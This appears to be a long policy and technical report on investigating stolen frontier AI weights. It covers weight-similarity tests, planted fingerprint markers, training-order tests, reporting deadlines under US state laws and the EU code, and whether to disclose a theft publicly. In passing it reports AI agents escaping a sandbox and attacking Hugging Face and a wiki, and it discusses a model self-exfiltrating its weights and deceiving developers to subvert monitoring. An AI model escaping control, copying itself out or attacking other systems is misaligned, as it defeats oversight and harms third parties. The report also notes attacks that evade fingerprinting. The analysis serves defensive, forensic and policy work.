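Suppose a layer has six units, and units 1 to 6 match units 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 5. The squared differences add up to 2, so *r* is 0.94. Six units can appear in 720 orders, and only six give an *r* at least this high: the perfect order and the five with one pair of neighbors swapped. So the p-value is 6/720, or 0.8 percent. If a second layer gives the same result, the combined p-value is about 0.07 percent.

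A p-value of 0.8 percent means that two independently trained models would match at least this well 0.8 percent of the time, not that there is a 0.8 percent chance the suspect model was trained independently. A developer that screened 1,000 unrelated models would expect about eight matches this strong, so it should require a much smaller p-value before accusing anyone.

Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs among 21 models with the same architecture as Llama-7B. The p-values were extremely small for all 69 related pairs, including Llama 2 and Llemma, which had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens. The test also showed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from Mistral, was related to Meta's Llama 2-70B. The p-value is exact as long as the developer's own training met some common conditions, whatever the other party did.

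A thief can defeat this version of the test by shuffling the hidden units, which leaves the model's answers unchanged. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a more robust version that uses two sets of weights in each layer, which a thief would have to shuffle in the same way to keep the model working. The test matches one model's units to the other's, once with each set, and checks whether the two matchings agree. It still detected the relationship after they replaced any one of a model's 32 main processing blocks with a newly trained one.

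The robust version has no mathematical guarantee against false positives, but its results on 141 pairs of unrelated models looked like ordinary p-values. Two models trained on the same data from different random starting points gave values between 0.027 and 0.81 at four stages of training. The lowest would wrongly count as a match at the common 5 percent threshold, which is another reason to set a stricter one.

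Heavy modification can weaken such tests. According to *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), long additional training and structured pruning, which removes whole parts of a model, can change the weights substantially. But pruning does not always hide a model's origin. Zhu and colleagues traced individual layers of Llama 3.2-3B back to Llama 3.1-8B, from which Meta had pruned it. The largest models they tested had 70 billion parameters, and the model in the illustrative cluster has about 29 times as many, so a frontier developer should try the tests on altered copies of its own model.

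Investigators who have the weights can also compare what happens inside the two models as they run. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) compares the internal patterns associated with refusing harmful requests. These patterns survived rounding, fine-tuning and merging (combining the weights of two models), but were vulnerable to changes that break a model's safety training. A thief who wants help with cyberattacks would probably make such changes.

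### The dispute over Solar Open 100B

A public accusation in South Korea in January 2026 showed how a similarity score can mislead. Seokhyun Ko, the head of Sionic AI, claimed that Upstage had derived its model Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, made by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Upstage was competing in a government project that required companies to train their models from scratch. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, Ko cited a similarity of 96.8 percent in parts of the models' LayerNorm weights, which adjust the scale of the numbers passing through each layer.

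Upstage replied the next day by disclosing its training records in a live-streamed public session. Newsspace (2026) reports that these included logs and checkpoints showing that training had begun from random weights. Upstage's chief executive also argued that LayerNorm weights look alike in any large model. Ko apologized on January 3.

Sionic AI's later analysis supports Upstage's objection. Ko had used cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction. LayerNorm weights are mostly positive and close in value, so almost any two lists of them score highly. For example, the lists 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.1, 1.0, 0.9 have a cosine similarity of 0.99, although one rises and the other falls. Subtracting each list's average first gives their correlation, which is −1.

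| Pair of models | Cosine similarity | Correlation after subtracting averages |
|---|---|---|
| Solar and GLM (the accusation) | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| GLM and INTELLECT-3 (a known derivative) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GLM and Microsoft's Phi (unrelated) | 0.99 | 0.02 |

The unrelated pair had a higher cosine similarity than the accused pair, so a single control comparison would have exposed the problem before the accusation. LayerNorm weights make up less than 0.0002 percent of the model, and Sionic AI concludes that these weights alone can't settle the question. Upstage's training records were therefore the more important part of its defense.

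Another claim from the same project is harder to dismiss. *National AI model project faces controversies over plagiarism claims* reports a correlation above 98.9 percent between the image-processing component of a Naver Cloud model and that of Alibaba's Qwen. Correlation subtracts the averages, so they can't explain that figure. However, Alibaba had openly released Qwen, so even proven reuse would not have been theft of secret weights.

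Leftover text in software is weaker evidence. In 2025, an anonymous author accused Huawei of building a Pangu model from Qwen and pointed to a Qwen copyright notice in the Pangu code (Zhang, 2025). The notice suggests that someone reused code, which open licenses often allow, but the weights could still be original. Huawei denied the accusation (Reuters, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025).

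### Markers planted before a theft

If the developer can't inspect the suspect model's weights, it can test for a marker, which it must have planted in its own model before the theft. The simplest marker is a secret prompt that the developer trained the model to answer in an unusual way.

Older markers of this kind often disappear. *KinGuard* (2026) found that fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data erased one called Chain&Hash. The paper's own marker still worked nearly 100 percent of the time after the researchers merged the marked model, based on LLaMA2-7B, with a mathematics model. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) plants, instead of a fixed answer, a statistical pattern in the model's answers on a chosen kind of text. After fine-tuning, this marker worked every time on three Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters, while two rival markers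 worked between 0 and 40 percent of the time.

False positives are rare if the answers are unusual enough. *FPEdit* (2025) measured a rate of 0 percent in its tests, though its markers survived less often as the researchers merged in more of an unmarked model. Not every marker needs to survive. Suppose a developer plants 20 prompts, and an unrelated model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving the planted answer to each. If a suspect model gives five of the 20 answers, the probability of at least that many matches by chance is about 1 in 64 billion, provided the prompts are independent and still secret.

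Most of these figures come from tests with ordinary changes to the model, and a determined thief would be harder to detect. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that completely bypassed ten recent fingerprinting schemes while keeping the models useful. A missing marker is therefore only weak evidence that a model was not stolen, although finding one is still strong evidence of a connection.

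Some markers survive distillation, which is training a model on another model's answers. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) tested its marker, PROSE, by training a new model on 1,000 answers from a marked version of Qwen2.5-3B. The marker was detectable in the new model even when only 50 of the 1,000 examples came from the chosen subject. Five other markers failed in every distillation test. PROSE can therefore help catch distillation, but a match can't prove that anyone took the weights. A developer could plant both a marker that survives distillation and one that normally disappears. If the second also turns up in the suspect model, a copy of the weights is the more likely explanation.

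### Similar answers and shared mistakes

Models also have habits that nobody planted, such as favoring certain phrases or making the same strange mistakes. Shared mistakes are more informative than shared correct answers, which any good model would give. But a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), a search tool or a different randomness setting can change the answers. *Stemma* (2026) tries to reduce this problem by looking for boundaries between the kinds of answer a model gives, instead of comparing exact words. It reports a clearer separation between related and unrelated models than earlier methods.

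Similar training data can make unrelated models look like copies. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applied an existing similarity test to Pythia-1.4B, a small open model. Its similarity score was 0.80 with a separately trained model that used nearly the same data, and 0.77 with one of its own fine-tuned versions. The p-value for the separately trained model was about 0.00001, which would have supported a false accusation.

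Some methods instead choose the most similar model from a list, as *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) points out. These methods always name a source, even if the real one isn't on the list.

### Traces of the training order

Kuditipudi and colleagues also developed a more reliable test that uses the order of the training data. Models tend to remember text from late in training slightly better than text from earlier on. If the developer shuffled its data, an unrelated model has no reason to show the same pattern. The test has three steps:

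1. The developer selects passages at random from its training data and notes when the model saw each one.
2. It measures how probable the suspect finds each passage, preferably compared with an unrelated reference model.
3. It calculates the correlation between these probabilities and the training order.

The correlation is usually tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many passages. The strength of the evidence grows with the square root of the number of passages. A correlation of 0.01 gives a p-value of about 16 percent over 10,000 passages, which is too high to be useful, but below 10⁻²² over a million.

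The researchers tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The p-value was at most about 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. In the three Pythia models with the weakest results, the fine-tuning that obscured the model's origin had also badly damaged its ability to predict ordinary text. The test also suggested that a widely used Pythia model was trained on a different version of the data than its documentation states.

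Many interfaces don't reveal token probabilities, but the developer can estimate them by checking how often the suspect model produces the expected next token. With 3 million passages and one answer for each, this gave a p-value of 0.00016 on OLMo-7B. At May 2025 prices for GPT-4.1 mini, the researchers estimated that a typical test would cost about $179. Price is therefore a minor obstacle, though whoever runs the suspect model could block an account that sends millions of odd requests.

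### Other explanations for a match

No single test separates stolen weights from every other history that two models might share.

| What really happened | Independence test on weights | Planted marker | Similar answers | Training order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone copied and fine-tuned the weights | Match | Match if it survives | Usually a match | Usually a match |
| Both companies started from the same open model | Match | No match if planted later | Often a match | No match for the developer's own later data |
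| Both trained separately on similar data | No match | No match | Sometimes a match | No match |
| The suspect distilled the developer's model | No match | Depends on the marker | Often a match | Not tested by Kuditipudi and colleagues |

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't distinguish a copy from a model that shares a common ancestor with the original. A frontier developer that trained from random weights can usually rule out a common ancestor, unless it has openly released a related model. The developer also has to rule out a legitimate copy, such as one a contractor holds under license.

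### What to save and how to present it

Much of this evidence is impossible to create after an accusation, so the developer should save it during training:

- several reference checkpoints, including early ones, with the hashes of every piece;
- the random seeds, training logs and order of the training data;
- the secret prompts, their expected answers and the dates of planting;
- results for unrelated models and for fine-tuned, merged and compressed copies of its own model.

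The training-order sample can be small. Five million passages of 64 tokens take up a little over 1 GB. The developer can give an outside party a dated hash of the prompt list, to prove later that it didn't invent the prompts after seeing the suspect's answers. It should reveal only a few prompts at a time, since a suspect who knows them can block them.

Fingerprints are part of AI forensics, the study of how to investigate cases involving AI systems. In *FALC*, Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026) describe a Forensic AI Life Cycle with seven stages: governance and quality assurance, data acquisition, data preparation, model development, integration, deployment and use. They list the records that an investigator might find for each stage. They think that deciding whether a model is stolen requires new methods of analysis, and they recommend starting with ordinary documents, audit results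 and version histories.

That advice suits cases where investigators can access the suspect model only through an interface, but it is too pessimistic when they have both sets of weights, because Zhu and colleagues' test already gives an exact false-positive rate. American federal courts consider whether experts have tested a method, how often it errs and whether specialists generally accept it. General acceptance is probably the hardest of these to show for methods this new.

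A blind test would help persuade a judge. A neutral expert could receive ten unlabeled models, including the suspect model, altered copies of the developer's model and unrelated controls, and report which ones match the developer's. The developer wouldn't have to hand over its whole model, because the simpler independence test works on a single layer. The case would still need evidence of how the defendant got the weights, such as network flow records or an employee's messages. An allied government might act on less evidence, such as a matching planted marker and a data transfer about the size of the weights.

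### Models that a thief runs in private

All these tests need the suspect model's weights, its answers or text that it wrote. A state agency could run a stolen model on an isolated network and never release any of these. If the thief rents machines, the provider's usage and billing records may be the only evidence available.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested whether published text alone can identify a model. In their method, the developer repeats the last part of its training with the data in a different order, then checks whether the text fits the original model better than the retrained versions. With 640 tokens of text from OLMo 2 7B, the median p-value was 0.0014, but a quarter of the trials gave 0.06 or more. On much smaller models, the method lost its statistical power after the suspect model was fine-tuned on about 1 percent as much data as the original training used. If the run on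 the illustrative cluster lasted 90 days, repeating its last 1 percent twice would cost about $1.8 million. The developer would also need to know which text to test.

Finding no copies, like finding nothing in incomplete logs, should only slightly lower the developer's estimate of the probability that its weights were stolen. If only 10 percent of thieves would expose the model where the developer could recognize it, an initial estimate of 30 percent should fall only to about 28 percent.

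## Who must be told, and by when

None of the three American state laws on frontier AI requires a developer to report stolen weights unless the theft leads to death or injury. The European Union's code of practice sets a five-day deadline for reporting stolen weights, but developers choose whether to sign it. Most other duties that a theft can trigger depend on something besides the weights, such as whether the company has listed shares, does defense work, kept personal data on the same machines, or has contracts that require notice.

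### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027. All three apply to developers that train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A developer based elsewhere is covered if people in those states can use its models, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The table follows the texts in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

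| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does theft count if nobody is hurt? | No | No | No |
| What starts the clock | Discovery of a critical safety incident | A determination, or a reasonable belief, that one has occurred | A reasonable belief that one has occurred |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | The same | The same |
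| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the Attorney General |
| Can the public request the report? | No | No | No |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York |

Every frontier developer must report, but the penalties apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Officials in all three states may pass a report to other government bodies, so a developer should assume federal agencies could see it.

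Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists New York's two starting points for the reporting deadline as alternatives. Reasonable belief normally comes first, so a cautious developer counts from then. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that Illinois's rules on published safety frameworks and audits start only in 2028. The law's section on incident reports contains no such delay.

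### Why theft alone does not count

The three laws define a critical safety incident in the same words. The part about weights lists unauthorized access, modification and exfiltration, followed by the condition "that results in death or bodily injury".

Theft of weights that has hurt nobody is not reportable under this part of the definition in any of the three states. A lawyer could argue that the condition applies only to exfiltration, the last item in the list, but a developer would then have to report an employee who opened a checkpoint without permission and not a foreign agency that took the whole model. California's act has a separate definition for whistleblowers that adds "damage to, or loss of, property", so the legislature could have included financial harm in the reporting duty but did not.

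The rest of the definition rarely applies to weight theft. It covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from an incident in which a model does something dangerous. A person copying a file doesn't meet that test, but a model that escaped its developer's control and copied out its own weights might, because the laws count intangible property. Even then, the developer would still have the original, so it is unclear whether the weights would count as "lost". The laws also exclude a fall in the value of the developer's shares.

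The 24-hour rule has the same gap. It applies when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but a theft counts as a critical safety incident only after it has injured someone. A developer that learned a terrorist group had its weights would have no duty under these laws to notify anyone until the first injury. In New York and Illinois, a reasonable belief is enough, but the developer must reasonably believe that both the theft and the injury have happened.

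An earlier, broader version of New York's RAISE Act would have covered compromised or released weights if the event gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it brought key definitions into line with California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

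Another reason a theft early in training may fall outside the laws is that they define a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter for each token, if the model uses all its parameters every time. The 2-trillion-parameter model in the illustrative cluster would therefore cross the threshold after about 8.3 trillion tokens. A checkpoint stolen before then might not legally be a frontier model, even though the company was already a frontier developer.

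A large developer can still create a reporting duty for itself. SB 53 requires it to publish and follow a framework that covers the security of unreleased weights. If the developer promises in that framework to notify the government of a suspected theft, breaking the promise can lead to a $1 million penalty.

### How the July 2026 incident fell outside California's law

Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California said the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The law's wording supports that conclusion on most points. Its parts on weights and on loss of control require death or injury, and none was known. The public accounts don't suggest damage near $1 billion.

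The part of California's AI law that best fits the incident covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. It requires a materially increased catastrophic risk and excludes behavior that an evaluation was designed to elicit. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI had switched off its models' safety filters to measure their hacking ability, and that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation. The exclusion is narrower than KQED reports, because it appears only in the part on deception, and a test designed to elicit hacking is not necessarily designed to elicit deception of OpenAI. A developer in the same position could reasonably have reported the incident as a precaution.

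In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models that are still in training or evaluation. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company's proposed trigger, conduct that could bypass another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. That would have covered the attack on Hugging Face, but it would still not cover a person who steals OpenAI's own weights.

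### The EU's five-day deadline

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American threshold.

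The Act doesn't list theft of weights as a serious incident. The definition quoted by DLA Piper (2025) covers death, serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. Until someone misuses the model, a theft might fit only the category of harm to property. Recital 115, part of the Act's introduction, mentions model theft under cybersecurity protection, not incident reporting. The Act alone is therefore weak grounds for a duty to report a theft that has caused no further harm.

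Developers that sign the EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach, "including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights", within five days of becoming aware that their model was involved. The wording "(self-)exfiltration" covers both theft and a model that copies itself out. The first report may leave out facts that the developer doesn't yet know. The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days after resolving the incident.

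It is less clear when the five days begin. A signatory has to report if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model led to the breach, but the code doesn't explicitly cover a suspicion that weights were exfiltrated. However, it also lists cyberattacks as serious breaches, so the five days may begin when an intruder has read the weights without permission, even if nobody has yet proved that a copy was taken. A signatory could object that the Act defines a serious incident more narrowly and that, under the code's own glossary, the Act prevails. That argument might succeed in court, but a company that had promised to report exfiltration would have trouble explaining why it didn't.

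Signing the code is optional, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says developers may show compliance with the Act in other ways. Meta declined to sign in 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fines are for breaking the Act, so missing a deadline in the code is evidence against a company but not automatically an offense. EU officials must keep confidential business information secret, and act legal reports that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

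### Investors, defense and personal data

Other laws apply because of the type of company the victim is or what else the intruder accessed. In the table, CIRCIA is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, and GDPR is the EU's main privacy law.

| Duty | Who is covered | What starts the clock | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | American companies with publicly traded shares | The company decides that the incident is material | 4 business days | The public |
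| CIRCIA, once a final rule is in force | Larger companies in critical sectors, under the draft rule | Reasonable belief that a substantial incident occurred | 72 hours | CISA |
| Defense contracts | Contractors with protected defense information | Discovery of an incident that may have exposed it | 72 hours | Defense Department |
| GDPR | Companies that control personal data under EU law | Reasonable certainty that an incident compromised the data | 72 hours | Privacy regulator, plus the people affected if the risk is high |
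| California and New York privacy laws | Companies that hold residents' data | Discovery of a breach | 30 days | The residents; state officials in many cases |

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, treats an incident as material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. A $200 million loss might be small for a very large company, but losing its technical lead could still matter to investors. The SEC's definition of an incident includes any unauthorized event that "jeopardizes" the confidentiality of information, so a company doesn't need proof that the weights were stolen. The company must decide whether the incident is material "without unreasonable delay", and can't delay the disclosure deadline by postponing that decision until the investigation ends.

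The company can leave technical details out of the filing if they would hinder its response. It can also delay the filing if the US Attorney General determines that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first delay lasts up to 30 days. Extensions can bring the total to 60 days, or 120 in extraordinary national-security cases, and the SEC can grant more. Requesting a delay does not itself extend the deadline, and the FBI expects the request as soon as the company decides that the incident is material. The lead should therefore discuss a possible delay with the FBI before that decision. The SEC's staff says that such a discussion does not by itself make an incident material.

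A late or misleading filing can lead to SEC penalties and shareholder lawsuits. In 2024 the technology company Unisys agreed to pay $4 million after describing its cyber risks as hypothetical when it knew of two intrusions in which gigabytes of data were stolen. Banking groups asked the SEC in 2025 to repeal Item 1.05, so lawyers should confirm that it still applies before using this timetable in 2027.

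CIRCIA would come closest to a general federal duty to report a theft of weights. CISA published a draft rule in April 2024, then moved its target for the final rule from October 2025 to May 2026. The duty begins only when a final rule takes effect, so a developer should check the rule's status when it updates its playbook. The draft would require a report after a "substantial loss of confidentiality", and the theft of a frontier model would probably qualify. The public can't obtain the reports through freedom-of-information requests, and regulators can't base a penalty solely on them. If a company fails to report, CISA can subpoena it and ask the Justice Department to enforce the subpoena.

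The usual defense contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, covers an incident in which someone "may" have copied protected information, so suspicion is enough. The affected system must hold protected defense information or provide certain critical support; military use of the model doesn't by itself bring the weights under the clause. The contractor must then keep images of the affected systems for at least 90 days. If that meant every server in the illustrative cluster, the host-memory images alone would take up 4.1 PB. A contractor can lose the contract for missing the reporting deadline and can face a fraud claim for lying about its compliance.

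Privacy laws apply if the intruder also took personal data, such as users' conversations. Under the GDPR, failing to notify can bring a fine of up to €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the notification deadline from 72 hours to 96 and requiring reports only for high-risk breaches, so the rules are worth checking again before 2027. The weights may also contain personal data, because models can memorize parts of their training text. The EU's privacy regulators concluded in 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. If investigators can extract people's details from the stolen model, its theft may be a reportable breach even if the intruder took no customer files.

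### Contracts and export controls

Contracts often set shorter deadlines than the law does and may explicitly cover suspected incidents. A business customer might require notice within 24 or 48 hours if an intruder could have reached its data or its own fine-tuned model. A cloud provider usually wants to know promptly about a hijacked account. These notices are confidential only to the extent the contract provides, and a company that fails to send one may owe damages or lose the customer.

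The developer should notify its insurer early because it can lose coverage if it gives notice late. Many cyber policies require notice as soon as practicable and the insurer's approval before the developer hires investigators. The developer should agree on investigators with the insurer when it buys the policy, so that the investigation doesn't have to wait for approval.

Export-control law applies to stolen weights only in unusual cases, because it controls what a company sends abroad, and having a file stolen does not ordinarily count as exporting it. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licenses to export the secret weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, but in May 2025 it announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

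Military technology is the main exception. Anyone who knows, or has reason to know, of a transfer of controlled military data to China or another embargoed country must immediately inform the State Department. This rule could apply to stolen weights if the developer had fine-tuned the model on such data. Lawyers might disagree about whether a theft is a "transfer" or whether the weights still contain the data, but those doubts are a poor reason to delay notifying the department.

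### A timeline for 2027

Suppose a developer finds on Monday, March 1, 2027 (day 0) that an intruder's account has read every piece of a checkpoint. The developer is publicly traded, sells in California, New York and the EU, and has signed the EU code. On day 3 investigators learn that the intruder also copied customer records. On day 9 the FBI finds a working copy of the weights on a seized server, and the developer decides the same day that the theft is material. As of day 9, nobody has been hurt.

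| Who must hear | Clock starts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer and cloud provider | Day 0 | As soon as practicable, so day 0 or 1 |
| Customers with a 48-hour clause for suspected incidents | Day 0 | Day 2 |
| Defense Department, if the machines held protected information | Day 0 | Day 3 |
| CISA, if a final CIRCIA rule is in force | Day 0, on a cautious reading | Day 3 |
| EU AI Office | Day 0 on a cautious reading; day 9 on a narrow one | Day 5 or day 14 |
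| EU privacy regulator | Day 3 | Day 6 |
| Investors, through Form 8-K | Day 9 | Day 15 |
| Affected residents of California and New York | Day 3 | Day 33 |
| California and New York, under their AI laws | Not yet | None |

Days 5 and 6 fall on a weekend, so someone with authority to file has to be available. The SEC filing period could start before day 9 if the suspicion alone would matter to investors. The company can more easily defend waiting for proof if it has a record of considering that question on day 0 and again as evidence arrived.

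The state AI laws might never apply. If the company learned on day 40 that someone had used the stolen model in an attack that injured people, New York's deadline would be day 43 and California's day 55. A continuing danger to life would move both deadlines to day 41, when the company would have known about the theft for a month.

The reporting rules conflict most sharply over secrecy. The Attorney General can delay the SEC filing, but not the report to the EU. The EU code lets signatories redact parts of their routine model reports if their own country's national-security laws require it. For incident reports, it mentions only redactions required by EU law. An American company could therefore have promised the AI Office information that its own government wants kept secret. The company should raise the conflict with its government and the AI Office before day 5 and send an initial report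 that contains only what it may share. The code also allows a late report in "exceptional circumstances", but doesn't define them.

Private notices can also make the theft public too early. If hundreds of customers hear on day 2, one of them may talk to a journalist long before the SEC filing on day 15. The company should have a draft filing ready and stop employees who know about the theft from trading its shares. State privacy laws generally let police ask a company to delay telling residents, but the GDPR's deadline for telling the regulator has no similar exception.

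Reports written on different days may also contradict one another. A report sent on day 2 might describe a possible theft, and one sent on day 15 a confirmed theft. That is honest if each report gives the date and grade of its evidence. The contradiction looks much worse if the company told customers on day 2 that it had lost nothing.

### Whether the duty should begin at suspicion

The strongest reason to require companies to report a theft as soon as they suspect it is that proof may never come, for example if the flow records have expired. A duty that depends on proof would miss the thefts that skilled states are most likely to carry out. It would also give companies a reason to end their investigations early. An early report also gives a government more time to preserve evidence and warn other developers.

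California will begin publishing anonymized annual summaries of critical safety incidents in 2027, but the summaries will leave out most thefts as long as the injury condition remains. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Trust but Verify* that California needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

A duty to report early would produce false alarms. If ten developers each opened one level 1 case a week and five level 2 cases a year, a duty that began at level 1 would produce 520 reports a year, most of them about backups and forgotten jobs. A duty that began at level 2, the first level that counts as a suspected theft, would produce 50. A small office could read that many, so the number of reports is a good argument against requiring developers to report every alert, but a weak one against requiring them to report suspected thefts.

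The need for secrecy is a more serious objection to early reporting. An early report may describe a vulnerability that the company hasn't fixed, and an office that collects such reports from every developer would be an attractive target for the same intruders. Writing to five agencies would also take up responders' time in the first hours, when they have more urgent work. And a company that expects a report to lead to lawsuits may monitor less so that it has fewer suspicions to report.

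Requiring a short confidential notice at level 2 would avoid much of this. The company would send it within 72 hours to one federal agency, which would share it with the states. The notice would need only the time of the access, the model involved, whether the intruder is still active and a phone number. Technical details could follow through a secure channel once the company has fixed the vulnerability. The law should also protect the notice from use in lawsuits, as CIRCIA does for reports filed under it.

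Deleting the injury condition from the state laws would go too far, because developers would then have to report any unauthorized access to weights, including an engineer's harmless mistake. It would be better to require a report when the access could have exposed a usable copy. Developers should still have to report if a log is missing, because otherwise those with the worst logs would have the fewest duties.

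## Whether to tell the public

A frontier developer without publicly traded shares may never be legally required to announce that someone stole its weights, so it usually has to decide for itself whether to tell anyone beyond the agencies, customers and individuals it must notify.

### The case for an announcement

The same intruder may have entered other developers' systems, and those developers can search their records only if they know what to look for. In October 2026 the security company Sentra noticed suspicious activity in several customers' cloud accounts and told another security company, Wiz. *Trusted by Default* (Morrow, Johnstone and Read, 2026) reports that Wiz then found someone using credentials from an account associated with Qubole, a data company, to enter several victims' systems. The post also explains how other companies can check for the same activity.

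A public announcement helps other defenders much less if it omits the intruder's methods and any technical traces. In *"Black October" for AI Developer Platforms*, Read and McCarthy (2026) counted at least nine platforms that disclosed incidents in October and added three more by November 3. None of those three had yet shared these details. Publishing them also reaches victims whom nobody knows to contact.

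People exposed to misuse of a stolen model can limit the damage. If the model is good at finding software flaws, software makers can use the developer's copy to find and fix flaws before the thief exploits them. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organizations for this kind of work, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). A developer could do the same confidentially after a theft, but a hospital outside the group would not know to install updates faster. A public warning is much less useful if the stolen model is only slightly better than models anyone can download.

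Investors and voters also need to know about incidents to judge a company's claims about its security. After OpenAI's July 2026 incident, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called for far more detail so that others could learn from it (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). OpenAI published its long report a month later. But it refused to tell two members of Congress whether it knew of similar cases, according to one of them (Fortune, 2026).

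Disclosure can also mislead investors. A company that announces three intrusions may have better monitoring than one that announces none. As long as disclosure is voluntary, a company can look less secure than others because it reports intrusions more honestly.

### The case against

An announcement may prompt an intruder who still has access to delete evidence or copy whatever they have not yet taken. This is a good reason to wait until responders have closed every known way in, but it justifies only days or weeks of silence. Blocking outbound traffic may already have alerted the intruder.

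A public admission could also help a thief sell the weights by assuring buyers that the copy is real, although the thief can prove that by running the model. Bloomberg's source on the unauthorized use of Mythos supported the story with screenshots and a live demonstration. Buyers would learn more from the checkpoint's name, exact size or file hashes, so the company should leave these out of its statement.

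The company has a stronger reason for secrecy if an intelligence agency is watching the server that holds the stolen copy, because an announcement could lead the thief to move the copy. The company can't judge this risk alone, and the agency may always prefer to wait a little longer, so the company should ask the agency to request any delay in writing, with an end date.

The hardest objection to answer is that companies may stop looking for thefts if they have to announce the ones they find. Suppose a company has a 10 percent chance of a theft in a given year and would lose $100 million in business by announcing one. Better logs that raise its chance of noticing a theft from 40 to 90 percent would also raise its expected losses from announcements by $5 million a year.

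That incentive disappears if outsiders expose half of the thefts the company misses and each exposure costs it $200 million. But a state may run stolen weights in private for years, so outsiders may expose far fewer. If they exposed only one missed theft in ten, each exposure would have to cost the company $1 billion to remove the incentive. Penalties for late disclosure are unlikely to be enough, so someone independent also has to check that the company keeps adequate logs.

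Announcing a breach may harm a company less than it fears. In November 2026, after Fireworks AI disclosed two breaches, Claims Journal reported that the company was discussing new funding at a valuation of $30 billion to $40 billion, up from $17.5 billion in July. The talks were still under way, and Fireworks runs models mainly for other companies, so this is weak evidence of how investors would react to the theft of a frontier developer's own weights.

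### Four middle courses

A company can tell some people and not others, or publish some facts and hold back the rest.

| Course | Who can act on it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential report to the government | Investigators and regulators | Outsiders can't check when the report arrived or what officials did with it |
| Sharing among developers | Security teams at other developers | Companies outside the group hear nothing |
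| Delayed publication | Everyone, but later | The company may keep extending the delay |
| Publishing the method without the loss | Anyone who defends a similar system | Nobody can prepare for misuse of a model they don't know is stolen |

The European Commission confirmed in September 2026 that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about a German wiki that AI agents had hijacked. The Commission would not say when the report arrived, according to Fortune, so the public couldn't tell whether OpenAI had reported promptly.

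In an account summarized by Greig, Google's security teams described the method used in LLMjacking but identified the victims only by region and industry. They reported that fraudulent charges reached $1 million at some organizations. This is enough information for a company to start checking its own bills and access keys. Leaving out names works less well for stolen weights, because there are so few frontier developers that readers could often guess the victim.

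These courses work best in sequence. A developer could tell the government and other developers within a day or two of suspecting a theft, publish the method once it has fixed the weakness, and announce the possible loss within 90 days of discovering it. An agency could request a fixed-length extension. If investigators rule out a theft within those 90 days, the developer has no loss to announce. If they can't, it should announce that it still doesn't know whether the weights were stolen.

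### The breach OpenAI kept private in 2023

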